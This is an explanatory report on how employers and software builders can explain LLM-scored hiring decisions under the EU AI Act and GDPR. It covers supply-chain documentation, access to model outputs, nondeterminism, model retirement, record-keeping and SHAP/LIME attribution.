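| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annex XI documentation | Base-model provider to authorities, on request | Training, design choices and reasons, data, computing power | None for the employer, which does not receive it |
| Annex XII documentation | Base-model provider to builder | Intended tasks, use policy, size, input limits, origin of data | Very little; could show that a text was too long for the model |
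| Model Documentation Form | Signatories of the Code to builders and authorities | Mostly the contents of the two annexes | The same as the annexes |
| Annex IV documentation | Builder to authorities | General logic, design choices, tests, use of other companies' models | Some, if the employer can obtain it |
| Instructions for use | Builder to employer | Accuracy, limits, how to interpret output, any explanation features | Depends on whether the product has such features |
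| Article 25(4) agreement | Between builder and supplier | Information, technical access and assistance | Depends on what the parties agree |
| Article 86 explanation | Employer to applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | This is the explanation itself |

The employer must write the document in the last row mostly from the instructions for use and its own records. If the instructions give only average accuracy, the employer can tell the applicant how reliable the product is in general, which is not what the applicant asked.

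### When the employer becomes the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without building a system. Suppose the employer has no screening product, and a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for scores out of 100. Under Article 25, a deployer counts as the provider of a general system if it changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The employer would then owe the technical documentation, the instructions and everything else required of a provider, even though it does not know how the system works.

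The same thing happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk product or makes a "substantial modification" to one. In the first case, a contract can allocate the obligations differently. The naming rule could apply to an employer that renames the screening product "Careers Assistant". It is harder to say whether an employer that rewrites the product's instructions to the model has substantially modified it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on that question.

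The company that first supplied the chatbot must cooperate with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The last item is probably the most useful for explaining a decision, because an employer that can test the system can change one line of a CV and see what happens to the score.

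None of this applies if the original supplier "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then still have every duty of a provider, but no right to the supplier's help. In practice, it would have to stop using the chatbot for this purpose or risk being unable to comply.

A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude high-risk uses. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems consider how a company presents its product as a whole. The draft dates from 19 May and is not strictly binding, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An exclusion does not work if the company's examples or general positioning promote the excluded use, according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy. A chatbot company that advertises CV screening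 could therefore have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

The large model companies have tended to allow their models to be used for consequential decisions under certain conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit and insurance. Google's policy of December 2024 required human supervision for automated decisions that could materially harm people's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified person to review the output in high-risk uses, including hiring tools, but only for consumer-facing products and not for dealings between businesses.

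A rule that permits hiring decisions after human review is hard to read as a clear ban on using the system for hiring. These policies would therefore probably not release the companies from cooperating with an employer that followed them. An employer that automatically rejected everyone scoring below 70 would be in a worse position, since OpenAI could say that its policy excluded that use.

These conditions also did not require anyone to explain a decision. They may even leave the applicant with a weaker right to an explanation. If a recruiter properly reviews every score, the applicant loses the GDPR right and has to rely on Article 86.

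### What the contract has to secure

In the main example, the builder of the recruitment product buys access to a model. Article 25(4) requires the builder and its supplier to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the builder needs "to fully comply" with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

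This duty extends to the makers of open models. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. The maker of a freely downloadable model may therefore owe no documentation under Article 53 and still need a written agreement with every builder that puts the model into a high-risk product. It is hard to see how that would work for a model that thousands of companies have downloaded without contacting the maker.

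*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), another CERRE paper, examines what suppliers should have to share. Companies including Microsoft, which sells access to models, gave support or input to the series, although CERRE says that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Schnurr proposes that suppliers should have to answer a builder's request only if the information is necessary for a specific obligation under the Act. The more a supplier's component affects the risks of the finished product, the more the builder could ask for, so it could ask for a lot about a language model that writes the score itself.

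Schnurr suggests that suppliers could tell builders how a model's performance varies between inputs and over time, what might make it deteriorate, what logs they keep, and when they update the model. These suggestions cover risk management, data, accuracy, monitoring, incidents and record-keeping, but Schnurr does not work out what suppliers should share to support interpretable output or human oversight, the obligations closest to explanation. A builder negotiating for help with Articles 13 and 14 has to draft those terms largely from scratch.

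Article 25(2) exempts suppliers that exclude high-risk uses, but Article 25(4) does not. Schnurr would extend this exemption to Article 25(4), so that suppliers do not acquire duties for products they never knew about. A supplier could not rely on the exclusion if it had a contract concerning the high-risk product and its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of and accepted the use. Without this limit, a company could sell to recruitment firms and avoid the duties by excluding recruitment in its terms.

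The builder may have no contract with the base-model provider, because it might reach the model through a cloud company or another firm's general-purpose assistant. Schnurr recommends that information follow the existing contracts, so that each company obtains what it needs from its own supplier and passes it down. This is more practical than expecting a small software company to identify and negotiate with every firm above it. However, one company with a weak contract can cut off information to everyone below it, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not cover the agreements higher up the chain.

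The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but it had not yet done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote. The nearest official text is a set of model clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, which the European Commission (2025) describes as a working document that does not reflect its official position. A benefits agency could use those clauses when it buys a finished product, but they do not cover the harder negotiation, in which the product's builder seeks concessions from a much larger model company.

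A builder that receives inadequate documentation can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. The channel accepts complaints that a base-model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to inform builders. A refusal to agree proper terms under Article 25(4) falls outside those articles. The builder must identify itself, but the Commission treats complaints as confidential. The employer can use the channel only if it has become a provider, and the applicant cannot use it at all.

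### What a builder would need to know

Punzi and colleagues worked out in detail what the Act requires of a recruitment product that uses another company's model. They developed a checklist with the software and compliance teams of a partner bank, and six of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their hypothetical system uses the model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision.

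The group divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 questions to go with them. Some are easy to answer, such as which languages the system supports. One question is which features of a candidate the builder assumes will predict job performance. Another is whether the builder has "visibility on the whole computation process", including the parts that other companies' components perform. A builder that uses a closed model does not have this visibility.

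For seven sample questions about scoring, the paper suggests evidence that a builder could collect and marks which items are specific to open models.

| What the builder wants to show | Evidence with any model | Additional evidence with an open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which features of a CV matter | The prompt; tests that remove parts of the CV | Analysis of feature importance |
| How the system arrives at a score | The model provider's documentation; reasons for the choice of metrics | The scoring algorithm |
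| Whether scores disadvantage a group | Tests with varied applicant profiles | Results on standard benchmarks |
| How recruiters can interpret a score | Results of interpretation methods that work on the output | Feature attribution on the model's internal numbers |
| Whether a model update caused errors | Version control; monitoring for unusual outputs | Reports from tests run after each change |

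The last column makes closed models look worse in some respects than they are. A builder with interface access can run a benchmark, and can also send the same 200 CVs after every announced update and compare the scores. Neither test requires the model's parameters, although the builder may not know that a closed model has been updated.

The column also overstates the advantage of open-weight models. If a language model writes the score "58" as text, a builder who downloads its parameters still won't have a scoring algorithm that a recruiter or judge could read. The clearest advantage in the list is running attribution methods on the model's internal numbers, though how much that would add to an explanation is a separate question.

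The checklist is a good guide to what a conscientious builder should ask its supplier. It does not show how many of the 488 questions a real builder could answer, because the researchers worked with an abstract system and have not yet tested the checklist on a real product. They also want to include civil society groups and affected people in later work. An applicant, for example, might add questions about what a rejection letter would say.

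### What model companies disclose publicly

A builder with little bargaining power can fall back on what the model company discloses publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each disclosed about its flagship model and its practices. The average score fell to 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

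The fall does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators more demanding and scored some companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, so a low score could partly reflect a company's failure to take part. The models assessed, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, are no longer their makers' newest.

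The index captures little of what paying customers can learn in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that model companies increasingly share information privately, while public reporting on the effects of their models remains uneven. Some builders may therefore know considerably more than the index shows. This does not help the applicant or a journalist, who cannot get the same information by signing a confidentiality agreement.

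A high score would also not make individual decisions easier to explain. Even if a company fully disclosed its training data, computing power and safety tests, the employer would still not know what in this CV led to 58.

### Should the base-model provider owe more?

The builder is legally responsible for the finished product, but the base-model provider has most of the knowledge. Punzi and colleagues point out that model companies hold most of the technical expertise, training data, means to test models and bargaining power. When these companies withhold information, the builder struggles to show that its product complies, the employer struggles to oversee it, and the applicant gets a worse answer. Recital 101 in the Act's preamble gives base-model providers "a particular role and responsibility" because so many products depend on them.

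Placing heavier duties on the model company could also avoid much repeated work. If a thousand builders use the same model to assess CVs, each has to test whether the model treats career breaks or foreign degrees unfairly. The model company could run these tests thoroughly once and give every builder the results. Builders would still have to test their own products, since their instructions can change how the model behaves, but they would know which problems to look for.

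The usual reply is that a base-model provider cannot explain a decision it knows nothing about. The provider does not know that the employer set the cut-off at 70, how many people applied, or whether a recruiter overruled the score. It does receive some of the data, because the CV and the builder's instructions pass through its computers, although its contracts may prevent it from keeping or examining them. But even with the full text, it could not tell whether the CV belonged to a real applicant or was part of a test, or what happened after the model returned a number.

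Schnurr adds practical objections. Duties designed for high-risk products could extend to suppliers of ordinary digital services, such as a search engine that an AI agent consults. Model companies could face many speculative requests. Some might stop serving hospitals or recruiters if they could not tell what they would have to disclose. This last risk is hard to judge because suppliers have an interest in saying they might leave.

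These objections are convincing against making the base-model provider explain the rejection itself, but much weaker against requests that don't depend on knowing about a particular decision. The provider can say which version of its model answered on a given day, warn builders before it changes a version, and keep an old version available for testing. It can also measure how much a score varies when somebody sends the same CV twenty times. None of this requires it to know about the cut-off of 70, and most of it involves no trade secrets.

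Giving builders the fuller Annex XI documentation would help the applicant less. It could help a builder assess general risks, and information about bias in the training data might suggest what to test. But a description of what the model was trained to optimise would not show why one CV scored 58 and another 75. To find that out, the builder needs to be able to run the same model again with a different CV. The Digital Omnibus added technical access for testing to the list of what a supplier owes a company that turns its general system into a high-risk one. A builder that only buys access to a model has no such list to rely on and must negotiate for testing access under Article 25(4).

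## What a deployer can see and must record

Any customer of a model's interface can send a changed CV and compare the scores, even without a negotiated right to test. How much more the builder can learn depends on what the base-model provider returns with the text. Months later, the employer can explain a decision only as far as the records saved at the time allow.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the builder sees | Explanation methods it permits |
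| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | The score and the written reasons | Changing or removing parts of the CV and comparing scores; asking the model for its reasons |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write each of several alternatives | The same tests, with smaller effects visible |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of the model's reasoning | Looking for clues about what to test |
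| Raw reasoning | The full chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers | Searching it for particular details; where the builder can also edit it, checking whether the score changes |
| Weights | The model's parameters and internal states | Feature attribution from internal numbers; switching internal patterns off; rerunning the same model for years |

Providers of closed models do not always offer these in order. A builder may get a reasoning summary but no token probabilities.

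Token probabilities are useful because they show which other scores the model could have given. Suppose the model gives a score of 58 a probability of 50%, 62 a probability of 30% and 71 a probability of 20%. The average is 61.8, and one run in five would have earned the applicant an interview. If removing a career gap from the CV raised the average to 65, the builder would see an effect even if 58 were still the most likely score. With text alone, it might need dozens of repeated requests to notice. Models that reason before answering complicate this, because the probabilities then describe only the score that follows one line of reasoning.

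Developers report that these probabilities are getting harder to obtain. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", where logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities. OpenAI says users cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, so if the rule still holds, neither model returns probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use the probabilities to measure confidence but got an empty list whenever the model had to answer in a fixed format. A screening product would normally use such a format to collect a score.

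Google's customers describe the same trend. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that probabilities were available from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports losing them from one day to the next. These are users' complaints, and some may describe temporary faults, so a builder should check the model it uses.

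Google has since released a model for making decisions. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, describes Gemini Decision 1 as giving "calibrated" yes-or-no, categorical and rubric decisions without writing any text. Calibration normally means that a model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibrated confidence might help a recruiter decide which scores to distrust, but it doesn't identify what in the CV affected them.

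### What the main providers return

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reasoning | Encrypted only | Encrypted only | Encrypted only |
| Reasoning summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request |
| Settings that control randomness | Vary by model | Removed from the October 2026 version of the interface | Deprecated in July 2026 |
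| Notice before retirement | At least six months for general models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | At least 60 days | Varies; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Requests to a retired model | Fail | Fail | A newer model may answer |

A builder can have the complete reasoning behind the 58 in its own files but be unable to read it. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude's replies include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt only to continue the conversation. A different model writes the readable summary, and newer Claude models return it only if the customer requests it. Claude may refuse if asked to write out its internal reasoning in its answer. Google also returns only summaries and encrypted "thought signatures". If the builder did not turn summaries on before the applicant's CV arrived, it has none to look up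 later.

Open-weight models provide the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can process it for the company's open-weight models, and notes that its hosted models will not offer it "for the time being". This text may not reflect the real reasons for an answer.

### Why the same CV may not score 58 again

If the employer sent the same CV again, it might get 58, 61 or 55. One cause is the partly random choice of each token. The probabilities come from a number z that the model gives each possible token:

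pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while a temperature close to zero makes the software pick the most likely token almost every time. The usual advice for getting repeatable results was therefore to set T to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers who use the October 2026 version of its interface can no longer set the temperature, and trying to do so returns an error.

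Without that setting, the builder has to measure the variation by repeating the request. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate. Even if all twenty scores fall below 70, the chance of reaching 70 on any one run could still be 14%, because a streak like that would then happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The variation matters far more to an applicant who scored 69 than to the applicant who scored 58.

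Even with the temperature set to zero, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Model servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

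In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they rewrote the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched. Customers of a closed model cannot make this change, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can, with some loss of speed.

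The effect can be larger when a model reasons at length, because it has more opportunities to diverge. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model without random sampling and changed only the hardware setup and the number of requests processed together. Its accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

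### When the model changes

A product can switch models without its builder changing anything. Some Google customers request "gemini-flash-latest", which lets Google choose the version. Google pointed that name to one model in January 2026 and to another in May.

Naming an exact version is safer but not always enough. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, Google announced in its release notes that Gemini 3.8 Flash would answer requests for the older model. A builder that logged only the name it had requested would have a false record from that day on. According to Google's *model versions*, its cloud platform has instead typically returned an error for retired models, which is inconvenient but shows the builder that something has changed.

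New versions of a model can behave very differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the March version of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time when asked whether a number was prime, and the June version 51% of the time. Those models are out of date, and prime numbers have little to do with CVs, but the study shows why a builder cannot assume that its earlier tests describe the current version. The builder's own changes matter too. Piernot notes that even an unchanged model can behave differently as the logic around it changes.

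Providers eventually withdraw old versions. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing the shutdown. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June, so nobody can repeat Karvonen and Marks's CV experiment with that model through Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but has set no date. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers who need a model for longer.

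### The record to keep

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the other high-risk rules, neither applies until December 2027. The Act doesn't list the fields that a recruitment product's log must contain, so a log could satisfy a narrow reading of the Act and still be useless for explaining a score. An employer that wants to answer applicants needs the following for each decision.

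| What to save | What it can show later | What the employer loses without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model requested, the model named in the reply, the platform and the time | Which model produced the score | Any way of knowing which model to test |
| The original CV and the full prompt | What the model received, including the builder's instructions | Evidence of a missing page or a harsh instruction |
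| Retrieved documents, such as a hiring policy that the product looked up | What else could have influenced the score | The text as it stood that day, if somebody has since edited it |
| Settings, including reasoning effort and output format | How to repeat the request | The ability to tell a changed setting from a changed model |
| Every output, including discarded ones, and any reasoning summary | How much the scores varied and what reasons the model gave | Evidence that the 58 was typical |
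| The cut-off and anything the software did to the score | How a 58 became a rejection | The distinction between the model's part and the employer's |
| What the reviewer opened, changed and decided, and why | Whether a person really took part | Proof of human involvement, on which the GDPR right depends |

The prompt and the CV need separate entries because the model may never see the CV as the applicant wrote it. A product may score only the information it has extracted from the CV, and Punzi and colleagues note that varied layouts make extraction difficult. If the product dropped the second page, the deployer could discover this by comparing the two texts, but not by testing the model on the shortened text.

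The builder should keep its own copy of its instructions. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but scheduled that service to end on 30 November 2026. After that date, a builder that had logged only a stored prompt's identifier would be unable to retrieve the text.

The builder holds most of these items, so the employer needs a contract that gives it access to them. The employer should also save the results of tests run on the model while it is still running, since no log produces these automatically. Suppose the builder tests twenty altered versions of each of the 400 CVs, and each request uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the prices Releasebot lists for Gemini 4 Neon, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, all 8,000 requests would cost about $192. If the provider gives notice before retiring the model, a builder that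 finds this too expensive could wait for that notice and use the remaining weeks to test the decisions that applicants might still challenge.

### A request after six months

Suppose the employer rejected the applicant on 1 June 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the applicant's letter arrives on 1 December. Anthropic retired the model the day before.

With a full record, the employer can still explain how the procedure worked, what the model received, what it returned, and how the cut-off turned the score into a rejection. The employer can check the CV for extraction errors and look for instructions about career gaps. If the builder averaged five sampled scores, the employer can report how much they differed. It can pass on the model's written reasons, as long as it does not present them as established causes.

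The employer can no longer test the reasons given for the score. If one of them is a two-year career gap, nobody can remove the gap from the CV and see whether Sonnet 4.5 would have scored it higher. The employer can say which parts of the CV mattered, or what change would have led to an interview, only if somebody ran those tests before 30 November. A record that the gap was in the prompt shows only that the model could have used it.

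The employer should first check whether another company still offers the model. Amazon, for example, sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on its Bedrock platform. If Sonnet 4.5 is still available there, the builder can send the saved prompt with the saved settings and test changes to the prompt, though small numerical differences may remain.

Otherwise the builder might use Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement. If the new model also gives the CV 58, it may have done so for different reasons. Close agreement across all 400 applications would make the comparison somewhat more informative, but any explanation based on it would still describe a different model. The new model is better suited to giving the applicant a fresh assessment, which may be more useful to them than an explanation of the old one.

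If the employer kept only the CV, the score and the rejection letter, it could explain little beyond the cut-off. With an open-weight model and a full record, it could load the same model file in December and run all the tests.

### How long to keep it

A record this complete contains a lot of personal data, sometimes about health or family. The GDPR requires the employer to keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. German employers commonly delete rejected applications after about six months, because an applicant has two months to raise a discrimination claim and three more to sue. The letter of 1 December could therefore arrive just after the employer has lawfully deleted the data.

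Other laws require longer storage. Regulation B generally makes American lenders keep consumer credit applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

An EU employer would find it hard to justify keeping a CV while deleting the prompt and output that show how it was scored. In *Rijkeboer*, a 2009 case under the law that preceded the GDPR, Rotterdam had stored residents' data for long periods but, after a year, deleted the information about who had received it. The Court of Justice held that this did not fairly balance the residents' right of access against the burden of storage, unless keeping the information longer would be excessively burdensome. By analogy, an employer that keeps CVs for two years in case of future vacancies should not delete the prompts and outputs after a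 month.

The employer can reduce the conflict by storing records about the system separately from records about individual applicants. Model versions, general instructions, cut-offs and tests on invented CVs need not contain any applicant's data, so the employer can keep them for years. It can delete individual prompts, outputs and reviewer's notes once the period for claims has passed, and suspend deletion if an applicant asks for an explanation. Removing an applicant's name does not make a record suitable for long-term storage, because a work history can easily identify someone.

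## Measuring which parts of the input mattered

While the model is still running, a builder can hide part of a CV, send the rest and see how the score changes. Feature attribution combines many such tests to give each part of the input a number estimating how much it contributed to the output. The two most common methods, LIME and SHAP, require only that the builder can send the model inputs and read its outputs.

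### Imitating the model near one CV

LIME, which dates from 2016, is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that has to hold only for inputs similar to the one in question. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, describe the method before adapting it to prompts. For the CV that scored 58, it would work like this:

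1. Divide the CV into parts, such as words, sentences or fields.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of parts removed, and describe each copy with a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present.
3. Send every copy to the model and record the score.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the ones and zeros.

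The result is a formula:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present, and bᵢ is the attribution for that part. LIME can also add a penalty that pushes bᵢ to zero for unimportant parts, which leaves fewer attributions to read.

The formula holds only near this CV, so the coefficient for a career gap may be quite different for another applicant. It also assumes that the effects of the parts add up. Lauziere and colleagues tested this assumption on a very easy task, the sum 3 + 2. They put different instructions and worked examples, some of them wrong, before the sum and ran all 8,192 combinations through two open-weight models. A formula with one coefficient per part explained 72% of the variation in one model's performance and 77% in the other's. Most of the rest must have come from interactions between parts.

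### The Shapley value

SHAP, introduced in 2017, takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP the players are the parts of the input, and the winnings are the model's output. The score for part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that does not contain i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and n is the total number of parts. v(S) is the model's output when given only the parts in S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding part i to S.

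The parts of a CV can be revealed one at a time, in any order. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. The Shapley value is the average change that part i makes across all the orders.

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with every part hidden. Two parts that always have the same effect get the same score. A part that never changes the output gets zero. If the output is the sum of two other outputs, each part's score is the sum of its scores for those two outputs. The first property is especially attractive for explaining a decision because the scores account for the whole difference.

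### Three fields of one CV

Suppose the builder wants to measure the effect of the applicant's experience (E), career gap (G) and address (A). It writes a neutral value for each field: the experience of a typical applicant, continuous employment, and an address that gives only the country. Using either the real or the neutral value for each field gives eight versions of the CV. The builder sends each version to the model 30 times and records how often the score reaches 70, the employer's cut-off. These figures are invented.

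| Fields shown as the applicant wrote them | Share of 30 runs that lead to an interview |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 |
| E | 0.80 |
| G | 0.30 |
| A | 0.50 |
| E and G | 0.40 |
| E and A | 0.80 |
| G and A | 0.20 |
| E, G and A (the real CV) | 0.20 |

Three fields have six possible orders. Each field comes first in two of them and last in two, so the change measured in each of those positions counts twice in the average.

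| Field | Change when revealed first | Change when revealed second | Change when revealed last | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | +0.30 | +0.10 after the gap, +0.30 after the address | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| Career gap | −0.20 | −0.40 after experience, −0.30 after the address | −0.60 | −0.38 |
| Address | 0.00 | 0.00 after experience, −0.10 after the gap | −0.20 | −0.08 |

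For experience, the calculation is (2 × 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.00) / 6 = 0.17. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to −0.30, which is the real CV's 0.20 minus the neutral CV's 0.50.

The builder should not report the address score as a finding. Each share comes from only 30 runs, so the address score has a standard error of about 0.06. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.04, so the builder cannot distinguish the effect from noise. The builder also cannot tell the applicant that the address made no difference, which matters because an address can be a clue to ethnicity or class. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error. The career gap score is more than six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

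The exercise takes 240 calls to the model, which cost less than $6 at the 2.4 cents per request in the earlier Gemini 4 Neon example. But each additional field doubles the number of versions. Ten fields would need 1,024 versions and 30,720 calls, or about $740 for one applicant. SHAP software therefore normally tests only a sample of the orders or combinations.

The average can also obscure what happened with the CV the applicant actually sent. When the gap and the address are showing, the share is 0.20 whether or not the experience is revealed. The experience's average effect of +0.17 comes entirely from versions of the CV in which at least one of the other fields is neutral. Neutralising only the gap raises the share from 0.20 to 0.80, a much larger change than the gap's average effect of −0.38. An employer should keep all eight shares, because the three Shapley values alone don't contain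 this information.

LIME would give similar numbers. If it weighted all eight versions equally, its coefficients would be +0.175, −0.375 and −0.075. But its formula would predict a share of 0.325 for the real CV, whereas the observed share is 0.20. Giving more weight to versions close to the real CV would reduce that error.

The best-known SHAP algorithm, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of regression with different weights. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that these weights are larger for versions with very few or very many parts showing, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see. With three fields, the formula must be exactly right for the neutral CV and the real CV, and the other six versions count equally. The coefficients then equal the Shapley values in the table.

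### Random output

Shapley's formula assumes that v(S) is a fixed number, but a language model can give the same CV different scores on different runs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which of the formula's guarantees still hold when the scores vary.

The first property to fail is that the scores add up. In the calculation for the CV, the share for "E and G" is added when experience is revealed after the gap and subtracted when the address is revealed last, so it cancels out of the total. If the software queries the model again each time it needs this share, it may get 0.40 once and 0.47 the next time, and the difference remains in the total.

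Storing each result and using it everywhere, as the table does, restores the guarantee. It also cuts the queries needed for three fields from 24 to eight, or from 720 calls to 240 at 30 runs per query. However, Naudot and colleagues point out that stored results can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging more runs makes the scores steadier, but does not make them add up if the software draws new runs each time.

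An irrelevant part of the input is guaranteed a score of zero only if it made no difference in the results that the builder observed. An address that has no effect on the model will still usually get a small score, because two samples of 30 runs rarely agree exactly. If the software prints the scores without standard errors, users have no warning that a small score may be due to chance.

The builder can measure changes in a numerical score directly, but to attribute the model's written reasons to parts of the CV, it first has to turn each text into a number. Naudot and colleagues did this when GPT-4.1 mini suggested diagnoses from lists of symptoms. They removed symptoms and used another model to measure how similar in meaning each new answer was to the original. This shows which symptoms changed the answer most, but not in which direction. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language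 models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

### What counts as a part of a CV

Before testing, the builder has to decide how to divide the CV. Single words produce too many parts to test and rarely mean much alone. Removing a word may have a large effect if it is "not", or none if it is one of five mentions of "manager".

Larger units are usually more practical. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which splits a prompt into meaningful segments. In one code-writing example, two segments received over 78% of the total attribution. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses still larger blocks. It sets each component of a scenario described to the model either to the scenario's value or to an average one, as in the CV example.

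The scores depend on how the builder divides the CV. If the builder treats the gap and the address as one field, only four of the eight versions remain, and the Shapley value for experience falls from +0.17 to +0.15, even though the model and the CV are the same. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a CV in which several passages convey the same thing. If three sentences all suggest that an applicant is a parent, removing any one of them may not change the output, because the model can still infer it from the other two.

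### CVs that nobody would write

Attribution methods estimate which parts of a CV mattered by testing artificial versions of it. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and neutralising one field can make it contradict another. For example, if the work history is changed to show continuous employment, the cover letter may still mention two years away from work. The model's score for that version might reflect the contradiction more than the removal of the gap.

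Analysts often average the absolute values of a feature's SHAP scores over many cases and conclude that the model does not use the feature if the average is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a function for which this conclusion is wrong. All the real data lie on a ring, and one feature scores exactly zero at every point on it, although the function depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and its values there make the score cancel out.

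An average score of zero for addresses therefore does not prove that a screening product ignores them. A dishonest builder could design a product to respond differently to the strange inputs that SHAP produces. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the average also covers unusual combinations. A small average then justifies discarding a feature. The method suits CVs that a builder has already reduced to fields, but not free text, which has no columns to shuffle.

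### Neutral compared with what?

An attribution always compares the input with a neutral value, so its meaning depends on that value. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains why a small financial language model gives the sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" a sentiment score of 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. The neutral sentence replaces "earnings" with "financial statement", refers to the year instead of the quarter, and omits "strong". It scores −0.04. The Shapley values are +0.95 for "strong", +0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the period.

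Those numbers are sensible, and a proof by Chen and Guo explains why. If a word raises the score in every context, compared with its neutral replacement, its Shapley value cannot be negative. The proof holds for any neutral text the researcher picks, so it does not help with choosing one.

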